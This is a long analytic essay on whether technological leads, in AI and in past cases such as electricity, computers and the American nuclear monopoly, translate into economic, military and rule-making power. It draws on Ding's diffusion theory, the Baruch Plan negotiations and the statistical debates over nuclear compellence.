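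The Pentagon has moved faster with office software, although using a chatbot to speed up report-writing does not change how a brigade fights. In July 2025 it agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website where about three million military and civilian staff could use Google's Gemini. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the newest models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release. If the Pentagon achieves this, American forces will lose little of a six-month national lead waiting for access, unless a developer and the government disagree about the terms of use, as happened with Anthropic.

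A ruler who fears a coup may want AI that tracks every unit, because it could help him or her to command battalions directly and to watch generals for signs of disloyalty. On Talmadge's account, using AI this way would make the army worse at fighting, however good the software was. Autonomous weapons might have the opposite effect. A swarm of drones has no officers who could plot against the ruler, so the ruler might be able to let it act independently without fearing that it would join a coup, provided that nobody else could take control of it.

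## Does inventing a technology first matter more than spreading it?

Leading-sector theorists expect power to go to the country that dominates innovation in the new industries of its time. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, regardless of who invented it.

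A government that accepts the leading-sector view should closely guard a six-month lead in AI, while one that agrees with Ding should worry more about whether its hospitals, banks and factories use AI well.

### What each theory predicts

A leading sector is a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. The country that pioneers it earns monopoly profits until others learn to make the same products. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, has written that great powers historically became dominant "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors" (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?*, 2024).

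Ding's theory applies only to general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) gives three criteria for them: the technology keeps improving for a long time, a wide range of sectors can use it, and its full benefits come only after people have adjusted the other technologies that work with it. Ding explains why electric vehicles don't qualify in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. Advances in AI improve them, for example by predicting when they will need maintenance, but advances in electric vehicles do not transform AI.

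The benefits of a new technology take so long to arrive because other things have to change too. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. Owners gained more by giving each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory to suit the work. But this required new machine tools, new layouts and workers who understood both. American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb.

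| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the largest gains come | Soon after the invention | Decades later |
| Where the gains arise | In a few new industries, partly from monopoly profits | In most of the economy, from higher productivity |
| What a country needs | Brilliant inventors and advanced research | Many competent engineers, and schools that train them |

A rough formula shows why a widely used technology can matter more than a spectacular one:

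national gain ≈ (share₁ × gain₁) + (share₂ × gain₂) + …

When an industry becomes more productive, national output rises by roughly that productivity gain multiplied by the industry's share of the economy. Suppose country A invents a technology that makes one industry 50% more productive, but that industry is only 4% of its economy. Its national output rises by about 2%. Country B improves productivity by only 10%, but in industries that make up 60% of its economy, so its output rises by about 6%. A leading-sector theorist would reply that country A also profits from selling the invention to country B, and may use those profits to invent the next technology.

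### Three industrial revolutions

Ding compares the theories using three industrial revolutions. He told ECIPE (2025), a research institute in Brussels, that his question about Britain was how technology drove its rise, assuming it did. He does not claim to explain every reason a country became a great power.

Britain overtook France and the Netherlands between about 1780 and 1840. Ding credits this more to the gradual spread of machinery and the factory system than to the cotton industry. Leading-sector theorists can point to cotton's new spinning machines, such as the spinning jenny and the water frame, but Britain's industrial output and total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital) did not rise dramatically until decades after those inventions. Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), also contrasts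 the many uses of iron with the profits from cotton. Britain had institutions that helped mechanics learn to use these technologies, including mechanics' institutes that held lectures at night.

The delay alone does not rule out the leading-sector theory, because a new industry starts small. If cotton made up 2% of the economy and grew by 10% a year, it would at first add only 0.2 percentage points to national growth. Which industries became more productive matters more, so Ding also compares how far the benefits of iron and cotton spread to the rest of the economy.

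In the second case, from 1870 to 1914, the United States became the leading economy. A leading-sector theorist might have expected Germany to lead instead, because it was ahead in chemistry, with famous scientists and a strong education system. But the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries. It also led in spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, which are uniform enough to fit without filing. Ding thinks the country's larger pool of ordinary mechanical engineers was important.

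Electricity cannot explain much of this American rise, since most factories electrified later. The case for diffusion therefore depends mainly on machine tools and interchangeable parts. The United States also had a much larger home market than Germany and plenty of land, coal and oil, which would have helped it whether invention or diffusion mattered more.

Japan is the best test because the theories predict different outcomes. In the 1980s it excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to take over economic leadership. Instead, its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding finds that Japan kept pace with the United States in productivity growth in the industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it intensively. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers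 per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005.

Japan had other problems, including the collapse of its property and stock markets at the start of the 1990s. A weak home economy may have hurt banks and shops more than electronics companies, which could sell abroad. A leading-sector theorist could also say that the United States led better sectors, with Microsoft in software and Intel in processors. That explains those two companies' profits better than it explains why American companies that merely used computers pulled ahead of Japanese ones.

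Ding's book also has a statistical chapter, which examines the link between training in software engineering and the use of computers in a wider set of countries than the great powers. This tests whether skills help a technology to spread, but the claim that this spread makes a country a leading power still depends on the historical cases. Dedrick, Kraemer and Shih provide some separate evidence that skills matter. They found that the effect of information technology on a country's productivity depended on its human resources, its openness to foreign investment, and the quality and cost of its telecommunications.

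### Ding and his critics

In October 2025, the journal Asia Policy published four reviews of Ding's book with his reply (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). The reviewers mostly accept that earlier scholars paid too much attention to invention, but they are less sure that Ding's theory can guide a government today.

Drezner objects that historians can recognise a general-purpose technology after it has transformed an economy, but a government has to choose one in advance. If green technology turns out to have wider uses than AI, a country that trained AI engineers may have prepared for the wrong technology. Even a government that chose correctly might wait decades for the benefits, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Drezner also finds the theory "devoid of politics" because it overlooks the people who lose out when a technology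 spreads and may try to stop it.

Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify these technologies early, for example by counting how many different classes of patent use vocabulary related to a technology. He also thinks governments can at least avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He suggests that leading-sector policies may be easier to pass because they benefit a small, organised group, while the benefits of diffusion are spread across the economy. This helps to explain why governments favour what he considers the wrong policy, but it doesn't show how they could overcome the opposition.

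Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which schools and institutions will help a technology spread. Otherwise, one could call any country's institutions good just because a technology spread there. Ding accepts that he can't specify them exactly. He argues that Britain's night lectures and, later, computer science degrees in the United States served the same purpose of giving more people the relevant engineering skills. He thinks decentralised education systems may respond faster when the skills that employers need change, though he leaves this for others to test.

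David Kang's simpler explanation for Japan's failure is that it had too few people. China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with only a quarter of America's output per person. Ding replies that he is interested in efficiency as well as size, and cites Michael Beckley's indicator, which combines GDP and GDP per person. If China's economy only matched America's in size, China would still score a quarter as high as the United States on that indicator.

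Ding adds that Japan came close, with GDP per person peaking at about 85% of the American level and total GDP at 71%. But Japan had about half of America's population, so 85% of American income per person would imply an economy only about 43% as large. The two figures probably use different price adjustments. His claim that population alone is a poor measure of power is better supported.

Kang also cites a figure from Ding's own book that is more encouraging for China. Total factor productivity accounted for 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, so the country was not just adding workers and machines. Ding still judges the United States better placed to spread AI, partly because it has a wider base of computer scientists. He warns that a stronger role for the Communist Party will slow adoption by small and medium-sized Chinese businesses. But China's lead in industrial robots and the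 popularity of its open-weight models are reasons to doubt that adoption will be slow everywhere.

Even if Ding is right about economic power, that power might not give a country control over AI. Wei and Solingen point out that not every country that spreads technology well becomes dominant. They also ask what happens when a country depends on foreign platforms or standards. A country could raise its productivity with AI it rents from abroad but have little say over the terms.

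### How electricity changed armed forces

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind apply the diffusion argument to war. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electric controls for their guns, which together made a large difference. The dreadnought battleship, for example, relied on electrical communications and range finders to aim its heavy guns at long distances. Early writers on electricity had expected more spectacular weapons. One predicted electric "rays of destruction" in 1896, and a magazine imagined in 1911 that invisible currents would blow up stores of ammunition.

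Electricity also helped indirectly, by making factories more productive. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Looking only at electrical weapons would miss this effect, just as looking only at autonomous weapons might miss AI's indirect effects.

The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. The US Army also struggled to keep its electricians. Before the First World War, it paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills could earn $100.

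Ding and Dafoe use Britain and Russia to show why a strong civilian industry matters. Russia had tried hard to electrify its armed forces, and its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War. It was also the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904. But it had few electrical engineers and depended on foreign suppliers for important parts. When war cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from their radio messages and captured 100,000 men.

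Russia was poorer than Britain, so its problem might have been general backwardness. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which have few civilian uses and require a narrower set of skills. Russia did much better with submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and in 1912 it launched the first submarine that could lay mines. Its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 for British submarines there. The comparison supports their explanation, though it involves few ships and only one pair of countries.

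Other scholars, including Drezner and Michael Horowitz, have suggested that civilian technologies spread quickly to weaker armed forces and narrow the gap with stronger ones. Ding and Dafoe think such technologies can widen the gap, because an army needs engineers to adapt them to hundreds of jobs. Ukraine's AI-guided drones fit either view, since Ukraine has no frontier developer but has many software engineers. A country without those engineers might have found the same software much harder to use.

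The drones fit less easily with Ding and Dafoe's estimate that, if AI takes as long to spread as electricity did, its main military effects might not arrive until the 2050s. One successful use does not refute this estimate, just as Russia's mines did not mean it had an electrified army. But a government deciding what to buy this year may care more about the drones than about how quickly AI spreads across all its forces on average.

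### The same computers under different managers

Companies can also get very different results from the same technology. In the late 1990s, productivity grew quickly in American industries that used computers intensively, such as retailing. Europe had no such surge, although Europeans could buy the same computers. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) asked in *Americans Do IT Better* whether the United States was a better place to use computers or whether American companies were better at using them.

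A study of American multinationals operating in Europe found that they got more productivity from information technology than other multinationals there, especially in the industries behind the American productivity surge. Because these companies face European laws, workers and customers, location is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the United States and Europe.

American companies might still have chosen to work in the best places, so Bloom and colleagues looked at sites that changed owners. After an American multinational took over a site, the site's computers contributed more to its productivity. Similar sites that other multinationals took over did not improve in this way. The Americans could have spotted promising sites that looked ordinary in the data, but the comparison makes that explanation less convincing.

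Bloom and colleagues then combined their data with a survey of management practices. They attribute most of the American advantage to tougher "people management", which covers matters such as promotion, rewards and how companies deal with poor performance. Economists call technology and management complements when each makes the other more valuable. In a simple version,

gain from technology = a + c × M

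where M is a score for management, a is the gain a company would get with a score of zero, and c is the extra gain for each point. If a is 1% and c is 2%, a company with a score of zero gains 1%, while one with a score of 3 gains 7% from the same technology. These numbers are invented, but the study gives good reason to think that c was above zero for computers.

The same may be true of AI. A company that rents the best model can get less from it than a competitor gets from last year's model, if its managers don't change who does what. The finding also suggests that Ding's emphasis on engineers is too narrow. A country may need managers willing to reorganise as well as engineers who can make the technology work.

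### How far AI has spread by 2026

The share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years, which would be fast compared with the spread of electricity. But a firm can use AI without using it much, and Victor Seow, another of the Asia Policy reviewers, warns that people can disagree about what counts as successful uptake.

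Large companies have moved further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August) finds that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and AI's effect on profits can be hard to separate from everything else that happened in a year.

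Software should be one of the easiest places to see a benefit, because AI is good at writing code and programmers adopted it quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Programmers may be producing code faster than their colleagues can test it or decide what customers want. Some of the extra activity may also be worth little.

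All this resembles the early decades of computers. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "[y]ou can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", shortly before the gains of the 1990s. But we would also expect small gains so far if AI turned out to be less useful than its developers hope. Under Ding's theory, the gains can take a long time to appear, so we can't tell from a few years of flat profits which explanation is right.

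### Could AI spread itself?

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly. Electricity spread slowly because companies had to rebuild their factories and too few people had the right skills. AI runs on computers and networks that most companies already have. An AI system that could do a whole job might also supply the missing skills by reading a company's records, setting up its own software and training the remaining staff. A company could then add AI workers much as it hires people, without first redesigning everything around them.

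If this happened, both theories would need revising. The engineers in Ding's theory would matter less because AI would do their work. The first country to build such a system might gain a great deal before its rivals had anything comparable, as leading-sector theorists would expect. But open-weight models are only months behind, so its rivals could soon spread a similar system through their own economies.

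There are still reasons to expect delays. An AI accountant needs access to confidential records, and someone has to take responsibility if it makes a mistake. Regulators may require a person to sign the accounts. Employees who expect to lose their jobs may not help install the AI that would replace them. Very capable AI could solve some of these problems, but it can't make a chief executive trust it or a legislature change the law.

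Researchers could test whether AI is spreading faster by measuring the time between a system first doing a particular job reliably and half of employers using AI for that job. A lag of two or three years across many occupations would be much shorter than the lag for electricity. Researchers would also need to see higher productivity in industries that use AI, such as banking and health care, not just in companies that sell models and chips. Japan's experience in the 1990s shows that productivity can differ widely between industries that produce a technology and those that use it.

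Researchers could also repeat Bloom and colleagues' comparison with AI in place of computers. If AI can reorganise a company by itself, badly managed firms should benefit almost as much as well-managed ones, and countries with few engineers should be able to adopt it nearly as fast as the United States. If the best-managed firms still gain far more, AI is probably spreading the way earlier technologies did, even if faster.

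## What did the American nuclear monopoly win?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. This monopoly is the closest precedent for a large lead in a dangerous technology. It lasted 49 months, about eight times as long as the current American lead over China in AI. American leaders hoped the bomb would help them settle the future of Europe and decide who controlled atomic energy.

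### A small arsenal

For most of this period the United States had very few nuclear bombs. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimate that it had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, according to the historian David Alan Rosenberg. Through 1948 the air force had only about 30 aircraft that could drop them, all based in New Mexico.

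An attack with these weapons might not have won a war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

American officials thought they had plenty of time to build more bombs. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. It repeated those dates on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes an American war plan, Pincher, that assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that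 the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium it needed.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had made a much better forecast in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

### Three plans for the atom

Before the first test, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and to start talks on controlling it. They refused. But international control became a popular idea after Hiroshima, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work on it.

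The first detailed American plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after the two officials in charge. Robert Oppenheimer and the other consultants who drafted it did not believe that inspectors could reliably catch a country secretly making bombs in its own plants, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. Anyone else who mined uranium would then obviously be breaking the rules. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed, no single country would end up with all of them.

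President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch kept much of the report but made it tougher on violators and friendlier to private mining companies. He also wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing decisions on atomic matters, so that the Soviet Union, a permanent member, could not block its own punishment. Five days after Baruch presented the proposal, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order of the steps.

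| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | An authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | An authority owns dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest | A treaty bans atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of a series of stages | At the end, with a survey of Soviet resources near the start | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
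| What happens to violators | No automatic punishment | Swift punishment, perhaps by atomic attack, with no veto | Each country applies its own laws, and the veto remains |

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, though critics such as Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others could go to war with or without a vote in the Security Council.

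The order of the steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch was asking it to show both at once, before the United States decided whether to keep playing. The United States also kept making bombs during the talks and exploded two at Bikini Atoll that July.

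In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union was expected to veto the plan in the Security Council.

### Would a better offer have worked?

Oppenheimer thought Baruch had brought "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). Summerscales also writes that Soviet officials showed cautious interest in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. If so, Baruch's changes may have lost the United States a chance of agreement.

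Zaidi and Dafoe think the chance of an agreement was very small. Any agreement had to proceed in stages, and each stage would favor one side. If the Baruch Plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs, while the Soviet Union would have revealed the location of its mines and laboratories. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

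More inspection would have made the United States safer but the Soviet Union less safe. Inspectors who could find a hidden bomb plant could also tell American bombers where it was. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied one government without threatening the other. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had the same problem, since the international authority it proposed would have had staff all over the Soviet Union. Under its plan, the United States would also have given up its bombs last.

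The two governments did not want an agreement very much either. Many American officials thought the monopoly would last for years and that they could win an arms race afterwards, so they saw little reason to give up the monopoly. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have stopped.

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that international control might have been possible if Stalin had died in 1945 and a more accommodating leader had replaced him, or if the two countries had been equally strong. Equally strong countries could have given up the same things at the same time, so on this view the American lead made agreement harder. Historians still know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and nobody can test whether a better offer would have worked in 1946. But a more generous plan would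 probably have failed unless it had made Stalin feel safe without a bomb of his own.

### Did the bomb make Stalin give way?

Compellence is the use of threats to make a rival change what it is already doing. It is usually harder than deterrence, which only requires persuading a rival not to start something.

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more flexible about Eastern Europe. When they met in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The meeting broke up without agreement on the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Byrnes then took up international control partly because he saw that the bomb was not helping him negotiate. By the end of 1948 communists ruled both countries, as well as Poland, Hungary and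 Czechoslovakia.

Iran is a possible exception. Soviet troops stayed there past a March 1946 deadline but left in May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, though historians have found no record of one.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. The following month Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months, until it was clear that Western aircraft could supply the city. Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes. Fear of the bomb may be one reason, but they may also have wanted to avoid any war with the United States.

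The United States never told Stalin to leave Eastern Europe or face an atomic attack. These cases therefore show that merely having the bomb brought little influence, but not what an explicit threat would have done.

Several American generals favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was known as a pacifist, argued for threatening one. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no such war happened. The public was tired of war, the air force did not know where many of its targets were, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Officials also saw no hurry, because they thought the Soviet bomb was years away. Better intelligence about the Soviet programme might have made war more likely.

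### What the statistics can add

Political scientists have tested nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to force concessions, on much larger samples. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that nuclear weapons are unusually bad for this purpose, and they develop the argument in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. States usually make threats to get something a nuclear weapon would destroy, such as territory or the release of hostages. Using one would also do enormous diplomatic harm to the state making the demand, which seldom has enough at stake to accept that. Its rival knows this and may not believe the threat.

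Their data cover 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force.

| State making the threat | Share of threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Has no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Has nuclear weapons, and its target has none | 16% |
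| All other cases | 33% |

The nuclear powers had only ten successes, so these percentages could change if the researchers had judged a few cases differently. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for factors such as conventional military strength and the stakes, the difference between nuclear and other states was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that nuclear weapons do not help states compel others, but they do not conclude that the weapons make threats less effective.

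Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, divided into 52 pairings of opponents, and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that the stronger side is more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals. He argues that a crisis is a contest in taking risks. The side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more of them, so its opponent tends to back down first.

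The studies reach different conclusions partly because Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly ask whether having the bomb makes threats work better, while Kroenig asks whether having more bombs helps against another nuclear power. They also count different events. In 1964 Belgian paratroopers used American planes to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Kroenig's source, a standard database of international crises, records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann leave it out because the United States made no threat against the Soviet Union. By their account, about 85% of the crises in that database contain no coercive threat. But a nuclear power may sometimes get its way without threatening anyone, and a list of threats will miss those cases.

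Kroenig defended his result on the blog Duck of Minerva, writing that it also held in a sample that included states without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied on the same blog, in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, that the stronger and weaker sides had won at similar rates in his 20 crises. Another reanalysis, *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that his result disappeared under other reasonable ways of classifying the cases and building the model. His 52 pairings also come from only 20 crises, so they provide much less independent evidence than 52 separate crises would. Kroenig's finding looks more fragile than Sechser and Fuhrmann's.

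Sechser and Fuhrmann's result also suffers from the selection problem that affects studies of wars. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of the debate have neglected it. When states can see a crisis coming, those that still enter it are fairly evenly matched, so the nuclear balance doesn't predict who will win. When a threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to back out, so a large nuclear advantage should help. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, which is low but higher than Sechser and Fuhrmann's figure.

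This research offers little evidence about the monopoly itself. The earliest American threat on Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear powers dates from 1961, and Kroenig's main sample includes no crises from before the Soviet Union had a bomb. For 1945 to 1949, we have to rely on the history of episodes such as the Berlin blockade.

### What the United States gained

The monopoly probably helped the United States most by making it cheaper to protect Western Europe. American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while the Soviet army kept 175 divisions. With the bomb, the United States could promise to defend its allies without matching that army, and it formalized the promise in 1949 by joining NATO. We cannot tell how much the bomb deterred Stalin, because American military planners generally thought he wanted to avoid a war anyway.

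The early start also gave the United States a numerical lead that lasted long after the monopoly ended. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five.

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share some American knowledge of nuclear power with countries that promised not to build weapons. His Atoms for Peace programme led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker body than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted. It could inspect civilian plants but did not own the world's uranium. But Summerscales notes that some countries, including India, used the help they had received to develop weapons.

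### The treaty of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a major set of nuclear rules after both had built large arsenals. The two countries jointly chaired the disarmament talks in Geneva, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, the United States had roughly 30,000 warheads and the Soviet Union roughly 9,000.

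Under the treaty, only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 count as nuclear powers. Its other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was much easier for the superpowers to accept than the plans of 1946. Neither had to give up a weapon or admit inspectors to its bomb factories, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. The last big obstacle was an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would have served, and the two sides agreed quickly once the United States dropped it.

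Other countries still had a say in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-nuclear states insisted that it include a promise to pursue disarmament negotiations, and India refused to sign because it thought the treaty unfair. France and China stayed out until 1992. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the rules together, and they accepted few limits on themselves.

### Helping a rival to avoid accidents

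A leader may also want its rivals' weapons to be safer. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. The Kennedy administration described the idea openly, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

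The United States was less generous later. In the 1990s it turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks. After 2001 it helped Pakistan with training and physical security but decided not to hand over the locks themselves.

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that much about this kind of help depends on how complex the safety technology is. A government can explain the idea of a simple lock in a speech. But a more advanced system may be so closely tied to the weapon's design that engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time, which requires trust and may reveal secrets.

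According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has derailed official American-Chinese cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met near Beijing in July 2026, at a centre their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

An AI company could similarly publish a test that detects when a model is deceiving its users, and rivals could run it. Sharing a safety method would be riskier if it also made models more capable, or if a rival could use it only after seeing how the company trains its models.

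### How much does the monopoly tell us about AI?

One can reasonably argue that the nuclear monopoly does not refute the idea that AI will bring a decisive advantage. The United States never had enough bombs to disarm or conquer the Soviet Union, as the Harmon committee found. Bombs can only destroy and do not help build more bombs, whereas AI has many other uses and might speed up its own development.

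But the United States did not win everything even after its arsenal had grown. During the Korean War it had hundreds of bombs, far more than the Soviet Union, yet the war ended in 1953 with the border close to where it had started. The United States had good reasons not to use the bombs, including the danger to its allies and the revulsion that another atomic attack would have caused. A leader in AI might have similar reasons to hold back, especially if using its advantage required mass killing.

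The monopoly is stronger evidence about the contest over rules. In 1946 the United States was clearly ahead, but it could not get the Soviet Union to accept its plan. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty over which side goes first, and inspection might be harder. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development and that nuclear materials are easier to monitor than AI. The strategic value of additional nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of retaliating, but there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. A country that is behind in AI may therefore be even less willing than Stalin was to accept permanent second place.

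A country that leads in AI has more to offer others in exchange for accepting its rules than the United States had in 1946. The economic value of atomic energy was still uncertain then, but businesses around the world already use AI. The leader could offer access to its best models, much as Eisenhower offered reactor technology. That offer would be worth less to a country that could download a nearly equal model for free.

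## Do technological leaders write the international rules?

The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up a weapon it badly wanted. Most international rules require much less. Governments agree on which radio frequencies ships may use, or how one country's telephones connect to another's, because everyone loses if each country does it differently. They may still disagree about which rule to adopt, and one might expect the country with the best technology to get its way.

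In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner wrote that scholars of international cooperation had concentrated on how states could learn enough about one another to make everyone better off. He found that in communications, states mostly argued over who would gain the most, and the more powerful ones usually won.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on which one

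Suppose countries A and B need compatible equipment, and each has designed its own.

| | B uses A's design | B uses B's design |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's design** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| **A uses B's design** | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Both countries would rather share either design than not share one. But once they share a design, switching designs would help one country but hurt the other. Both shared outcomes therefore lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Good institutions can help states reach the frontier, but Krasner thinks power mostly decides where on it they end up.

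A technological lead can provide this kind of power. Suppose A's network is so large that A would get 2.5 from using its own design even if B did not join. A would then never accept B's design, which would give it only 2. B would get 2 by adopting A's design and 0 by refusing, so it would adopt A's design without A having to threaten it. If B could also get 2.5 alone, neither would give way and the world would have two incompatible systems.

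Krasner found that when states disagreed about basic principles and one side was much stronger, they made no common rules and the stronger states did as they pleased. One of his examples is remote sensing, the observation of Earth from space. The United States began photographing other countries with its Landsat satellites in 1972. Many governments wanted a right to refuse, but the United States did not need their help to take the pictures. The principles that the United Nations adopted in 1986 gave the photographed countries access to the images but no veto.

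This theory becomes circular if we judge which side is more powerful by who won, a weakness David Baldwin would recognise. Power would then explain every result without helping us predict any. To avoid this, we have to ask what each side could do without the other before we look at who won.

### Marconi and the closed network

Guglielmo Marconi's British company led the world in wireless telegraphy at sea in the early 1900s. It leased sets and trained operators to shipowners, and told the operators not to exchange messages with users of rival equipment except in an emergency. The company had many of the shore stations on the main Atlantic routes, so a ship with a German set might have had few stations to communicate with. In 1902 Germans complained that Marconi stations had refused messages from a liner carrying the Kaiser's brother.

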